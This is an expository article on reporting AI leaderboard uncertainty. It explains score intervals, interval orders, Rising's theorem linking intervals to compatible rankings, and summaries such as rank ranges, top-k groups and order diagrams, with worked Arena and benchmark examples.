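# Reporting AI leaderboards as sets of compatible rankings: score intervals, partial orders and linear extensions

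## What a leaderboard rank is and why it is uncertain

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their score on some test. Developers advertise their rank, and customers use it to choose a model. But each score is an estimate from a limited number of questions or votes, and a different batch could have produced a different order. A leaderboard could instead report every order compatible with the uncertainty in the scores. Statisticians can work out that set by putting an error bar around each score and checking which pairs of models have error bars that don't overlap.

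### From answers to a score

On a benchmark, every model attempts the same items (test questions or tasks), and a model's score is its average mark. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has 500 items, each a real problem report from an open-source Python project. A model solves an item if its fix passes the item's software tests. Each mark is therefore 0 or 1, and the score is the share of items solved.

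Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 items, a score of 80%. To quantify the uncertainty in that score, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary population of similar questions. The 80% is then an estimate of the model's average over that population. Its standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for a score $p$ on $n$ items. Here that is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 500} = 0.0179$, or about 1.8 percentage points. Such estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the population average about 95% of the time, so the usual error bar is 1.96 × 1.8, or plus or minus 3.5 points. The model's interval is therefore 76.5% to 83.5%.

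That band is wide for a leaderboard, where neighbouring models often differ by a point or less. It also shrinks slowly as items are added. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes 2,000 items instead of 500. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, points out that a 2-point gap between two models is often within the noise even on a few thousand items.

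The formula assumes that the items are independent, but often they are not. The reading benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this in real results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

### From votes to a score

Other leaderboards have no answer key. On Arena, the best known of them, visitors compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the one they prefer. The text leaderboard of Arena (2026) for November 22 drew on 9,241,799 votes about 427 models. A plain win rate would be unfair here, since some models meet weaker opponents than others. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap in strength:

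$$P(i \text{ preferred over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_j - \beta_i}}$$

If one model wins 60 of 100 votes against another, the gap in strength that reproduces this record is $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41. With hundreds of models, the software searches for the strengths that best predict all the recorded votes at once. This puts even models that were never compared directly on a common scale. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Arena, describes the procedure in an appendix. The software then converts the strengths to Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, in which a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. The 60-to-40 record corresponds to a gap of about 70 points.

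The November leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527 points, and Gemini 4 Argon came second with 1,520. Under the formula, a seven-point lead means that voters should prefer the leader in about 51 of every 100 direct comparisons.

These ratings have error bars too. The ranking software that Arena released publicly, when it was called LMArena, computes a 95% interval for every rating. In a version of the text table that shows the intervals, Arena puts the leader at 1526 ± 10, from 4,273 votes, and the runner-up at 1522 ± 5, from 20,779. The leader's rating could be as low as 1516 and the runner-up's as high as 1527, which would reverse their order. Arena now prints next to each rank the best and worst ranks that the intervals permit. Both models could rank anywhere from first to third.

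### True scores and what a 95% interval promises

The true score is the quantity that a leaderboard score estimates, and it depends on what the reader wants to know. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. If the model that scored 80% always gives the same answers, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80% and needs no error bar. The 3.5 points apply to its generalized accuracy. The choice between the two can change a ranking. In NIST's analysis of GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. On a preference leaderboard, the natural true score is the rating that unlimited votes from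 the same kind of visitors would produce.

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) defines a model's true rank as one plus the number of models with higher true scores. Nobody observes the true rank, so the leaderboard rank is only an estimate of it.

A score interval is a confidence interval for one model's true score. The "95%" describes the method that produces the interval. If someone reran the test many times with freshly drawn items and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true score. The interval from 76.5% to 83.5% either contains it or does not. A second test on 500 new items would have sampling error of its own, so its score would land inside the first interval only about 83% of the time.

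The guarantee also applies to one model at a time. Each interval, taken alone, contains its true value with the stated probability, which is called individual coverage. A ranking involves all the models, so it needs joint coverage, the probability that every interval contains its true value at once. With 20 models and independent errors, twenty 95% intervals are all correct with probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. Models that answer the same items tend to score too high or too low together, which raises this probability, but it stays below 95% unless the intervals all miss on the same occasions. Wider intervals can bring joint coverage up to at least 95%. The simplest method allots each of the 20 models a twentieth of the permitted 5% error, which widens the error bar in the coding example from 3.5 to 5.4 points.

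### Which orders the intervals leave open

*Uncertainty in Ranking* (Rising, 2021) uses a three-item example to introduce the step from intervals to rankings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intervals are 70–76% for model 1, 72–82% for model 2 and 78–84% for model 3, and that each contains its model's true score. Model 1 must then rank below model 3, because the top of its interval is below the bottom of model 3's. Model 2's interval overlaps both of the others, so model 2 could rank first, second or third.

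The relation "is below" is a partial order here. If A is below B and B is below C, then A is below C, and no two models are each below the other, but some pairs may have no order. The models in such a pair are incomparable. In the example, model 2 is incomparable with both model 1 and model 3. A linear extension of a partial order is a complete ranking that keeps every ordering in the partial order.

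Three models can stand in six orders. Half of them put model 3 below model 1, and the intervals rule those out. The other three survive, and for each of them there are scores inside the intervals that would produce it:

| Order, lowest to highest | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | 75% | 73% | 80% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 72% | 77% | 80% |
| 1, 3, 2 | 72% | 81% | 79% |

These are the linear extensions of the partial order. Rising shows that, for any number of models, they are exactly the rankings one can get by picking a score from each interval.

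Overlapping intervals do not mean that two models are tied. If they did, model 1 would tie with model 2, and model 2 with model 3, while model 1 was clearly worse than model 3, which is impossible if the ties are real. Overlap means only that the intervals do not establish which model is better. Paired differences, the gaps between two models' scores on the same items, may still separate them.

### What the error bar leaves out

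So far we have assumed that the intervals cover all the uncertainty in a score. But an error bar reflects only the variation included in its calculation, and an AI score can vary for several other reasons.

| Source of uncertainty | What could have been different | Does the usual error bar cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | Other questions of the same kind | Yes, if the calculation allows for related items |
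| Randomness in answers | The same model answers the same question differently | Yes |
| Prompt wording | The same question in other words or another format | No |
| Choice of tasks | Other subjects or benchmarks in the average | No, if it treats the tasks as fixed |
| AI judge | Another model grades the answers | No |
| Human voters | Other votes from the same public, or another public | The first only |

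A score interval computed from the spread of marks across items already covers randomness in the answers, even when each model takes the test only once. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from chance in the answers, and the spread of marks includes both. In one of his examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items, and chance in the answers makes up two-thirds of the variance. An evaluator can remove that part by asking each question many times, but the remaining third goes down only with more questions.

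Variation from prompt wording and judges is harder to account for. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separated out the variance due to prompts. Chatbot Arena's intervals, for instance, reflect only the sampling of its items, which are individual battles. The importance of each source varies by test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Messing attributes about 80% of the variance in the estimate to the items and under 3% to prompt wording; accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark with AI judges, prompt wording alone contributed very little of the variance, while the terms involving the judge made up 73%.

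In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) fixed the version of each AI judge, set it to its least random mode, and reran three standard leaderboards. For the main judge, 4 to 6 of every 9 neighbouring positions were statistically indistinguishable, mainly because of the choice of benchmark questions. The judge's own inconsistency was a minor factor. This is compatible with the result for judges, because rerunning one judge is a different experiment from replacing it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured both and found that a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time at an ordinary randomness setting, whereas different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. An error bar from repeated runs of a single judge would miss the disagreement between judges.

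The choice of tasks also makes a rank uncertain. Many leaderboards average over subjects or whole benchmarks, and a model can be strong on some and weak on others. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) therefore distinguishes a model's rank on a task already tested from its likely rank on a new one. The rank on a new task can be very uncertain even when there is little uncertainty about the rank on a tested one.

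Sampling formulas also don't account for faults in the benchmark or changes in how it is run. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes how the research group runs the coding benchmark, puts the share of faulty items at 5–10%. It also reports that the same models scored significantly better after February 2026, when Epoch upgraded its scaffold (the software through which a model reads files and runs commands), its test environments and its token limits.

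Adding items will not fix these omissions and can make their effects worse. In Messing's simulations, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because the interval narrowed while the error from prompts and judges did not shrink. If intervals are too narrow, some models are ranked above others when they should be left incomparable, and the set of compatible rankings may exclude the true order.

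Which rankings are compatible with the data? And is the answer still valid on AI leaderboards, where models answer the same questions, readers check the results before they are complete, one score averages many tasks, and some models get different prompts from others?

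## From score intervals to the set of compatible rankings

One comparison for each pair of models is enough to find every ranking that a set of score intervals allows. Write $L_A$ and $U_A$ for the lower and upper endpoints of model A's interval. Model A is above model B when

$$L_A > U_B$$

Model A is above model B when A's entire interval is higher than B's. If their intervals overlap, the pair stays unordered.

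### Why the rule gives a partial order

The rule would be useless if it could put A above B, B above C and C above A. It can't, because an interval's lower endpoint is never higher than its upper endpoint. Suppose that A is above B and B is above C. Then

$$L_A > U_B \ge L_B > U_C$$

so $L_A > U_C$, and A is above C. No model is above itself, since that would need $L_A > U_A$. Nor can two models each be above the other, because the same chain of inequalities would then put A above itself. The relation is therefore a partial order.

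A partial order of this kind is called an interval order, and Fishburn and Trotter define it with the same strict inequality. Not every partial order is an interval order. Suppose an evaluator has established only that model A is above B and model C is above D. No four intervals can represent that result, because any intervals that put A above B and C above D also put A above D or C above B. If A's lower endpoint is at least as high as C's, then $L_A \ge L_C > U_D$, so A is above D. If C's lower endpoint is higher, C is above B by the same argument.

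### Rising's theorem and its proof

By Rising's theorem, the linear extensions of this partial order are exactly the compatible rankings, those produced by picking a score inside each interval. To test whether a ranking is compatible, one only has to check it against a finite list of ordered pairs, rather than search through infinitely many combinations of scores.

The theorem assumes that no two models have the same true score, that every interval has some width, and that no two intervals share an endpoint.

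One direction is short. Take any compatible ranking, with a score $x$ for each model from inside its interval. If A is above B by the rule, then

$$x_A \ge L_A > U_B \ge x_B$$

so A has the higher score and ranks above B. This holds for every ordered pair, so the ranking is a linear extension.

For the other direction, start with a linear extension and find scores that produce it. Rising credits this half to a 1997 work by Trotter. The scores can be built explicitly by working up the ranking from the bottom. Number the models from 1 (lowest) to $p$ (highest), and let $m_k$ be the highest lower endpoint among the first $k$ models:

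$$m_k = \max(L_1, L_2, \ldots, L_k)$$

These values never decrease as $k$ increases, so they are already in the right order except for possible ties. Each $m_k$ also lies inside model $k$'s interval. It is at least $L_k$ by definition. To show that it is less than $U_k$, we use the fact that $m_k = L_i$ for some model $i$ that is either $k$ itself or ranks below $k$. If $i = k$, then $L_i < U_k$ because the interval has some width. If $i$ ranks below $k$, then $L_i$ can't be greater than $U_k$, because the rule would then put $i$ above $k$ and any linear extension would have to do the same. The two endpoints aren't equal, by assumption, so $L_i < U_k$.

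The only remaining problem is that several models may have the same value of $m_k$. A small step upward for each model separates them:

$$x_k = m_k + k\varepsilon$$

Every $m_k$ is strictly below $U_k$, so we can choose a positive $\varepsilon$ smaller than $\min_k (U_k - m_k)/p$. With these steps, the scores increase strictly from model 1 to model $p$ and each lies inside its own interval, so the ranking is compatible.

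The set of compatible rankings therefore depends only on the order of the interval endpoints along the scale. Shifting an endpoint doesn't change the set unless it passes another model's endpoint. Two models are unordered whether their intervals overlap by one point or ten.

### Intervals that only touch

The assumption about shared endpoints matters in practice because leaderboards round their numbers, which can make endpoints coincide. Suppose A's interval is 1517–1527 and B's is 1505–1517. The strict rule leaves the pair unordered, so some linear extensions put B above A. But no scores within these intervals put B above A, and the two can tie only at 1517.

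When intervals share endpoints, Rising replaces them with others that give the same partial order but have no endpoints in common. This is always possible because every interval order has such a representation, according to a combinatorics textbook from Runestone Academy. In effect, Rising treats touching intervals as overlapping.

*Ranking with Uncertain Scores*, a 2009 database paper by Soliman and Ilyas, uses the opposite convention. It ranks $A$ above $B$ when $L_A \ge U_B$, so touching intervals count as ordered. The construction above then works without the assumption about shared endpoints, because any model $i$ that ranks below $k$ in a linear extension must have $L_i < U_k$. This convention is mathematically simpler, but on a leaderboard it can firmly order two models only because rounding made their intervals touch.

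### Five models on Arena

Arena's text leaderboard offers a live example. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly account of the Arena tables, names the top five models for 9–15 November 2026. Arena gives the same ratings and margins:

| Model | Developer | Rating | Interval | Models it is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1526 ± 10 | 1516–1536 | Opus 5.5, Fable 5 |
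| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1522 ± 5 | 1517–1527 | Opus 5.5, Fable 5 |
| Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 1505–1517 | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1507 ± 6 | 1501–1513 | None |
| Claude Fable 5 (High) | Anthropic | 1504 ± 4 | 1500–1508 | None |

Both Google models are above both Anthropic models. For instance, Carbon's lower endpoint of 1516 is higher than Opus 5.5's upper endpoint of 1513. The two Google models have overlapping intervals, as do the two Anthropic models. Muse Wonder is incomparable with all four.

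The two Google models can be ranked in either order, and so can the two Anthropic models, which gives four arrangements. Muse Wonder can go at the top, at the bottom or in any of the three gaps in each arrangement, so there are 4 × 5 = 20 compatible rankings. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, so the intervals rule out 100. Arena's published order is among the 20, as a published order always is when every rating lies inside its own interval. The count covers only the relative order of these five models, and other models could rank between them.

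Argon's lower endpoint and Muse Wonder's upper endpoint both round to 1517, so the true endpoints could differ by a fraction of a point in either direction. If Argon's whole interval were above Muse Wonder's, only 14 rankings would remain. Arena also publishes rank spreads, which give the best and worst ranks open to each model. Muse Wonder's spread runs from 1 to 8, and it could not rank first if any model's interval were entirely above its own. The unrounded intervals must therefore overlap, which leaves 20 compatible rankings. Argon's worst rank of third is consistent with this, since it leaves room for both Carbon and Muse Wonder ahead of it.

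The ratings had moved slightly in the next edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), for 16–22 November. Carbon was at 1527 ± 10, Argon at 1520 ± 5 and Opus 5.5 at 1506 ± 6, while Muse Wonder and Fable 5 kept the same ratings and margins. Both Google models were still above both Anthropic models. This time Carbon's interval touched Muse Wonder's, again at 1517. If touching counts as overlap, the same 20 rankings of these five models remained compatible.

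The top five changed more. Gemini 4 Neon (High), another Google model, entered in third place at 1513 ± 9 and pushed Fable 5 down to sixth. Neon's interval, 1504–1522, overlaps with those of the other four. The only clear orderings in the new top five are Carbon above Opus 5.5 and Argon above Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 comes last of those three in a third of the 120 possible orders, so 40 are compatible with the intervals. Counting the pair whose intervals touch as ordered would reduce the 40 to 25, and we can't tell from the rounded figures alone which count is right.

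### The hidden condition: a box of scores

In the proof, each model's score can be anywhere in its interval, whatever the other scores are. For example, Carbon can be at the bottom of its interval while Muse Wonder is at the top of its own. With two models, the permitted scores fill a rectangle on a graph with one model on each axis. With three models they fill a rectangular block, and with any number statisticians call the region a box. The compatible rankings are exactly the linear extensions because every point in the box counts as a possible set of true scores.

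The method treats all of those points in the box equally, although some are much less plausible than others. Muse Wonder ranks first in four of the 20 November rankings. On the rounded figures, this requires Carbon to be within one rating point of the bottom of its interval, Argon to be at the bottom of its own, and Muse Wonder to be at the top of its own, so all three ratings would have to be wrong by nearly their full margins in the directions that favour Muse Wonder.

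Item-by-item results on a benchmark can rule out part of the box. Suppose model A solves 400 of 500 items and model B solves 390 of the same items, and B solves nothing that A misses. Their separate intervals are 76.5–83.5% and 74.4–81.6%. These overlap, so the box includes cases such as 77% for A and 81% for B. The average paired difference is 2 points in A's favour, with an error bar of 1.2 points, so a four-point lead for B is far outside that range. The box allows it because the separate intervals don't show whether the models solved the same items.

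Restricting the scores to a smaller region inside the box can remove rankings but never add any. Ignoring the links between scores may therefore leave too many rankings in the set of linear extensions, but the set still includes the true ranking whenever every interval contains its true score.

Without the box, a partial order may not describe the possible rankings exactly. For example, models A, B and C might have scores of $50 + t$, $50$ and $50 - t$, where $t$ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The order from highest to lowest is A, B, C if $t$ is positive and C, B, A if $t$ is negative. These are the only two possible strict rankings, and they disagree about every pair. A partial order that permits both must therefore leave all three pairs unordered, which permits all six rankings.

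Links of this sort arise on preference leaderboards because a vote for A over C counts in favour of A and against C. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a shared Bradley-Terry fit for the text leaderboard, which also estimates corrections for two biases in some of the votes. One bias favours the model on the left, and the other favours models from the same organisation as the one that answered earlier in the conversation. Since Arena estimates the ratings together, their errors may not be independent. The five printed intervals allow all 20 rankings in the example, but the votes behind those intervals might allow fewer.

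### Checking a single ranking

Readers often want to know whether a particular ranking, such as last month's or one from another leaderboard, is compatible with today's intervals. The obvious method is to check every pair of models to see whether the ranking contradicts the rule. Arena's text leaderboard has 427 models, so this means checking 90,951 pairs.

Rising gives a faster algorithm. It sorts the endpoints once, then goes through the proposed ranking from the lowest model to the highest. At each step, it compares the current model's lower endpoint with the smallest upper endpoint among the models not yet removed, including the current one. This one comparison is enough because the other remaining upper endpoints are at least as high. If the smallest upper endpoint is below the current model's lower endpoint, the ranking fails, because a model still to come lies wholly below the current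 one and should have appeared earlier. Otherwise, the algorithm removes the current model and moves on.

Consider the ranking Argon, Muse Wonder, Carbon, Fable 5, Opus 5.5, from highest to lowest. It looks quite different from Arena's published order, but it passes at every step:

| Model, lowest first | Lower endpoint | Smallest upper endpoint remaining | Result | A score that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
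| Opus 5.5 | 1501 | 1508 (Fable 5) | Pass | 1501.1 |
| Fable 5 | 1500 | 1508 (Fable 5) | Pass | 1501.2 |
| Carbon | 1516 | 1517 (Muse Wonder) | Pass | 1516.3 |
| Muse Wonder | 1505 | 1517 (Muse Wonder) | Pass | 1516.4 |
| Argon | 1517 | 1527 (Argon) | Pass | 1517.5 |

The last column comes from the construction in the proof, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. For example, Carbon's lower endpoint of 1516 becomes the running maximum, and the third step adds 0.3. Each score lies inside its model's interval, and the scores rise in the required order.

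Swapping Carbon and Fable 5 gives the ranking Opus 5.5, Carbon, Fable 5, Muse Wonder, Argon, from lowest to highest. Opus 5.5 passes as before. Carbon is next, but its lower endpoint is 1516 and Fable 5, which comes later in the ranking, has an upper endpoint of only 1508, so the algorithm stops and rejects the ranking.

Sorting takes a number of steps proportional to $p \log p$ for $p$ models. The rest stays within the same limit because the search for the smallest remaining upper endpoint only moves up the sorted list. Rising's pseudocode loops over the models by number and leaves the ranking order implicit, so the check can give the wrong answer unless the models are first renumbered from lowest to highest.

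### Where the idea came from

Soliman and Ilyas studied search results with missing information. In a sample of listings from a property site, 65% of the apartments had an uncertain rent. A search engine that ranks apartments from cheapest to most expensive can't give such a listing a single score, so Soliman and Ilyas gave it a range. In their example, three of five apartments have exact rents of \$600, \$800 and \$1,200, a fourth costs between \$650 and \$1,100, and the fifth has a "negotiable" rent, so it receives the full range of scores from 0 to 10. These ranges allow 10 possible rankings, which they identify as the linear extensions of a partial order. They also describe drawing a score from each range and sorting the results, so their 2009 work already contained both sides of Rising's theorem.

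An apartment's rent is certain to lie within its advertised range of \$650 to \$1,100 if the advertisement is accurate, but a confidence interval for a score can miss the true score. Applying the idea to statistics therefore required linking the intervals' error rate to the reliability of the whole ranking.

Klein, Wright and Wieczorek (2020), in *A joint confidence region for an overall ranking of populations*, connected score intervals to rankings in official statistics. The US Census Bureau had ranked the states by average travel time to work in 2011. Existing methods could express the uncertainty in one state's rank, but not directly in the ranking as a whole. Klein and colleagues used intervals with joint coverage to find a range of ranks for each state, then combined those ranges into a region for the overall ranking. Such a region always includes the compatible rankings, but Rising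 shows that it can also include rankings that no scores inside the intervals would produce.

Rising acknowledges that Klein and colleagues had used the interval order implicitly and that Soliman and co-authors had used it explicitly in a 2010 paper. Rising's 2021 paper adds the exact correspondence between the intervals and the rankings, and its statistical interpretation. If the intervals have 95% joint coverage, the set of linear extensions contains the true ranking with at least 95% probability.

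Later work at the Census Bureau aimed to produce smaller regions by estimating the differences between states directly. *The Ranking Project* lists a 2024 report by Wright on this approach. *Comparing Methods for Constructing Confidence Regions for Rankings* (2026) compared it in simulations with regions built from individual intervals, using survey data for nine states and for all 50 states plus the District of Columbia. The regions based on differences were tighter at all four error levels, from 1% to 20%, but the advantage was much smaller with the full list.

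## Summaries of the set: rank ranges, top groups and order diagrams

The 20 compatible rankings in the Arena example would fit on a page only because the example had five models. In the same mid-November table, the intervals of the seven models in places 4 to 10 all overlap one another, so those seven alone can be ordered in 7! = 5,040 ways. A leaderboard therefore has to summarise the set rather than list it, and most of the summaries in use either omit information or are easy to misread.

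### The range of ranks open to each model

Suppose a table has $p$ models, of which $a$ are above a given model and $b$ are below it. Every compatible ranking puts the $a$ models ahead of it, so its rank can't be better than $a + 1$. It can reach that rank. List the $a$ models first, then the model itself, then all the others. The same argument from the bottom of the table gives the worst rank:

$$\text{best rank} = 1 + a, \qquad \text{worst rank} = p - b$$

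A model can also take any rank between its best and worst ranks. When it is at its best rank, all the models unordered relative to it are below it. Moving these directly above it one at a time, from the top of the list down, lowers its rank by one each time and never breaks an established order.

Rising computes all the ranges by sorting the interval endpoints and sweeping along the scale. For a leaderboard, the sweep starts at the top with a counter at 1 and adds one at each lower endpoint. The counter's value at a model's upper endpoint is the model's best rank. A similar sweep from the bottom gives the worst ranks.

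Arena's rank spread is the same range. When Arena introduced it, it defined a model's best rank as one plus the number of models whose lower endpoint is greater than the model's upper endpoint, which is $1 + a$. The worst rank is one plus the number of models whose upper endpoint is greater than the model's lower endpoint. There are $p - 1 - b$ of these besides the model itself, so the worst rank is $p - b$. Read literally, the definition also counts the model itself, because its upper endpoint is greater than its lower endpoint, so the bottom model in a table of 427 could rank 428th.

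The spreads that Arena publishes leave the model itself out:

| Place | Interval | Models wholly higher | Other models not wholly lower | Range from the formula | Published spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1516–1536 | 0 | 2 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| 5 | 1500–1508 | 2 | 9 | 3–10 | 3–10 |
| 6 | 1500–1506 | 2 | 9 | 3–10 | 3–11 |
| 9 | 1493–1501 | 3 | 19 | 4–20 | 4–20 |

Rounding explains the mismatch in sixth place, where the eleventh model's interval seems to end at 1499, just short of 1500.

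A wide range of ranks can mean that many models have similar ratings rather than that the model's own score is poorly known. Gemini 4 Carbon, in first place, and an Amazon model, in 120th, both have a margin of ±10 points. Carbon's range covers three ranks and the Amazon model's covers 53, from 99 to 151, because far more models have ratings near the Amazon model's 1427 than near Carbon's 1526.

### Overlapping ranges are not ties

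Arena gives each model a unique place according to its rating and treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

Two models' rank spreads can overlap even when one is above the other in every compatible ranking, as with the first and fourth models in the table. Carbon's spread is 1–3 and Claude Opus 5.5's is 3–10, so either could be third. But their score intervals, 1516–1536 and 1501–1513, don't overlap, so Opus 5.5 is below Carbon in every compatible ranking. The two models are third in different rankings. Carbon is third if Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder are both ahead of it, and Opus 5.5 is third if only Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon are ahead of it.

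Among the top ten models, the intervals determine the order of 16 of the 45 pairs, but the tie rule would call 12 of those 16 tied. For example, Muse Wonder and the ninth-placed model share possible ranks 4 to 8, although their intervals are four points apart. Arena's help page uses safer wording, describing the spread as the range of possible ranks without mentioning ties.

If two models' rank ranges have no rank in common, the score intervals determine which is higher. The same is true if the ranges share only one rank, because two unordered models always share at least two. A compatible ranking can list every model that is above either of them, then place the two next to each other in either order, so each can hold both ranks. Carbon and Opus 5.5 share only rank 3, so one is above the other in every compatible ranking.

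### Rankings that fit the ranges but not the intervals

A ranking can put every model within its own range and still be impossible. Rising's counterexample has five intervals. Here it is with invented scores, and with rank 1 as the best:

| Model | Score interval | Models above it | Models below it | Rank range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78–84% | None | D, E | 1–3 |
| B | 74–80% | None | E | 1–4 |
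| C | 70–81% | None | None | 1–5 |
| D | 72–76% | A | None | 2–5 |
| E | 67–73% | A, B | None | 3–5 |

There are 25 compatible rankings. The four models other than C can stand in five orders: ABDE, ABED, ADBE, BADE and BAED. C can go into any of five positions in each.

To count the rankings that fit the ranges, choose places for A and E first. B, C and D fill the other three places, but B can't be last and D can't be first. The number of ways to do this depends on where A and E are:

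| | E third | E fourth | E fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| A second | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| A third | Impossible | 3 | 4 |

In total, 31 rankings fit the rank ranges, six more than the intervals allow. Three of the extra rankings (BDAEC, BDACE and CDABE) put D second and A third, although the intervals place A above D. The other three (ADEBC, ACEBD and CAEBD) put E third and B fourth, although the intervals place B above E. Rank ranges don't always admit extra rankings, and in the five-model Arena example the 20 rankings that fit the ranges are exactly the 20 compatible ones.

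Rising advises against plotting rank ranges, partly because they make it hard to see which intervals overlap. For example, the ranges 1–3 for A and 2–5 for D don't show on their own that A is above D. If the order came from score intervals, though, a reader who has every model's range can work out which models are above which. A model whose best rank is $r$ has $r - 1$ models above it, and these are the $r - 1$ models with the smallest worst ranks. D's best rank is 2, so one model is above it, and that must be A, whose worst rank of 3 is the smallest in the table.

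This works because the models above D are the ones with the highest lower endpoints. Each of them is above D and above every model that any of the remaining models is above, so its worst rank is smaller than theirs.

Rank ranges may not identify the order when an evaluator establishes it by comparing pairs directly. Suppose the only findings are that model W is above X and that Y is above Z. The ranges are 1–3 for W and Y and 2–4 for X and Z. Finding instead that W is above Z and Y is above X would give the same four ranges, so the evaluator has to publish the certified pairs as well.

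### Who could be in the top k

Many readers care only about the top of the table. A model could be in the top $k$ if its best rank is $k$ or better, and it must be there if its worst rank is $k$ or better. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, propose that leaderboards report both facts, certifying some models as inside the top $k$ and others as outside it. Arena's published spreads give the following numbers:

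| Top group | Models that must be in it | Models that could be in it |
|---|---|---|
| First place | 0 | 3 |
| Top 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Top 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Top 10 | 5 | 20 |

Only some selections of the models in the last column could form the group. Both Google models must be in the top three, which leaves six choices for the third member. So only six of the 56 ways to choose three models from eight are possible.

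The "could be" list also favours models with few votes. The 20 candidates for the top ten include a Moonshot model in 24th place, with a rating of 1485 ± 10 from 3,995 votes. They include none of the four models immediately ahead of it, which have ratings at least as high but shorter intervals. The "must be" list doesn't have this bias, because a model can get onto it only if the data put enough others below it.

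### Tiers and overlapping groups

Leaderboards could also sort models into tiers. Khosravi and Huo put a model in tier 1 if no model is above it. Otherwise, its tier number is one more than the highest tier number among the models above it. A model in tier 4 is at the end of a chain of four models, each above the next, so it can't rank better than fourth. They also prove an error guarantee for these statements.

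Models in the same tier are unordered, and some models in different tiers may be too. In the five-model Arena example, tier 1 is Carbon, Argon and Muse Wonder, and tier 2 is Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Only 12 of the 20 compatible rankings put every tier 1 model above every tier 2 model. The other eight put Muse Wonder below one or both of the tier 2 models, and a reader who assumes that everything in tier 1 is better than everything in tier 2 will wrongly rule them out.

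Tiers defined this way also favor models with less certain ratings. An OpenAI model in 23rd place has the same rounded rating as the Moonshot model, 1485, but it is in tier 4 and the Moonshot model is in tier 3. The OpenAI model has more votes (43,925), so its margin is only ±4, and this narrower margin establishes that more models are above it.

A stricter definition avoids the first problem by starting a new tier only where every model before the break is above every model after it. Rising gives a fast algorithm for finding these breaks. In the Census Bureau's travel-time data, it finds four groups, but one contains almost three-quarters of the states. On Arena, the strict definition is useless because it produces no breaks in the first 300 places.

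Tiers work well when the data separate nearly all the models. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), which compares nine models on accounting tasks, 34 of the 36 pairs differ significantly. The exceptions are two neighbouring pairs, Muse Spark 1.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 with Grok 4.5. The models therefore form seven tiers, two of which contain two models, and these tiers allow exactly the four compatible rankings. However, the correction for multiple comparisons only limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones to 5%. With 34 findings, that would allow one or two false ones on average, so the four rankings are not guaranteed to include the true one with 95% probability.

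*evalci* uses a simpler display for nine models' MMLU scores. It plots the scores in order and shades the gap between two neighbours if the difference isn't significant after a correction for all 36 pairs. It shades three of the eight gaps. It would shade all nine gaps in Arena's top ten, because none of the 16 pairs whose order the intervals determine are neighbours.

Overlapping groups can show those 16 pairs. *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance* (2025) describes a tool that displays "cliques", groups in which no two systems differ significantly. Applying this idea to the score intervals of Arena's top ten gives three groups: places 1 to 3, 3 to 8 and 4 to 10. Two models are unordered if they share a group; otherwise, the one in the higher place is above the other. With score intervals, the groups therefore contain the whole partial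 order, and each group needs only one line.

### Drawing the order

A cover diagram also preserves the whole partial order. It has a point for each model and an arrow from one model to a lower one when no third model comes between them. If A is above B and B is above C, there is no arrow from A to C, because the reader can follow the other two. Mathematicians call it a Hasse diagram when higher models are placed higher on the page. The diagram for the five-model Arena example has four arrows, one from each Google model to each Anthropic model, and none to or from Muse Wonder.

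The diagram doesn't show how far apart the scores are, so Rising recommends printing it next to a plot of the intervals. The diagram also becomes hard to read as models are added. Leaving out the implied arrows helps only if the order contains chains of three or more models. Arena's top ten has no such chains, so its diagram needs an arrow for each of the 16 comparable pairs.

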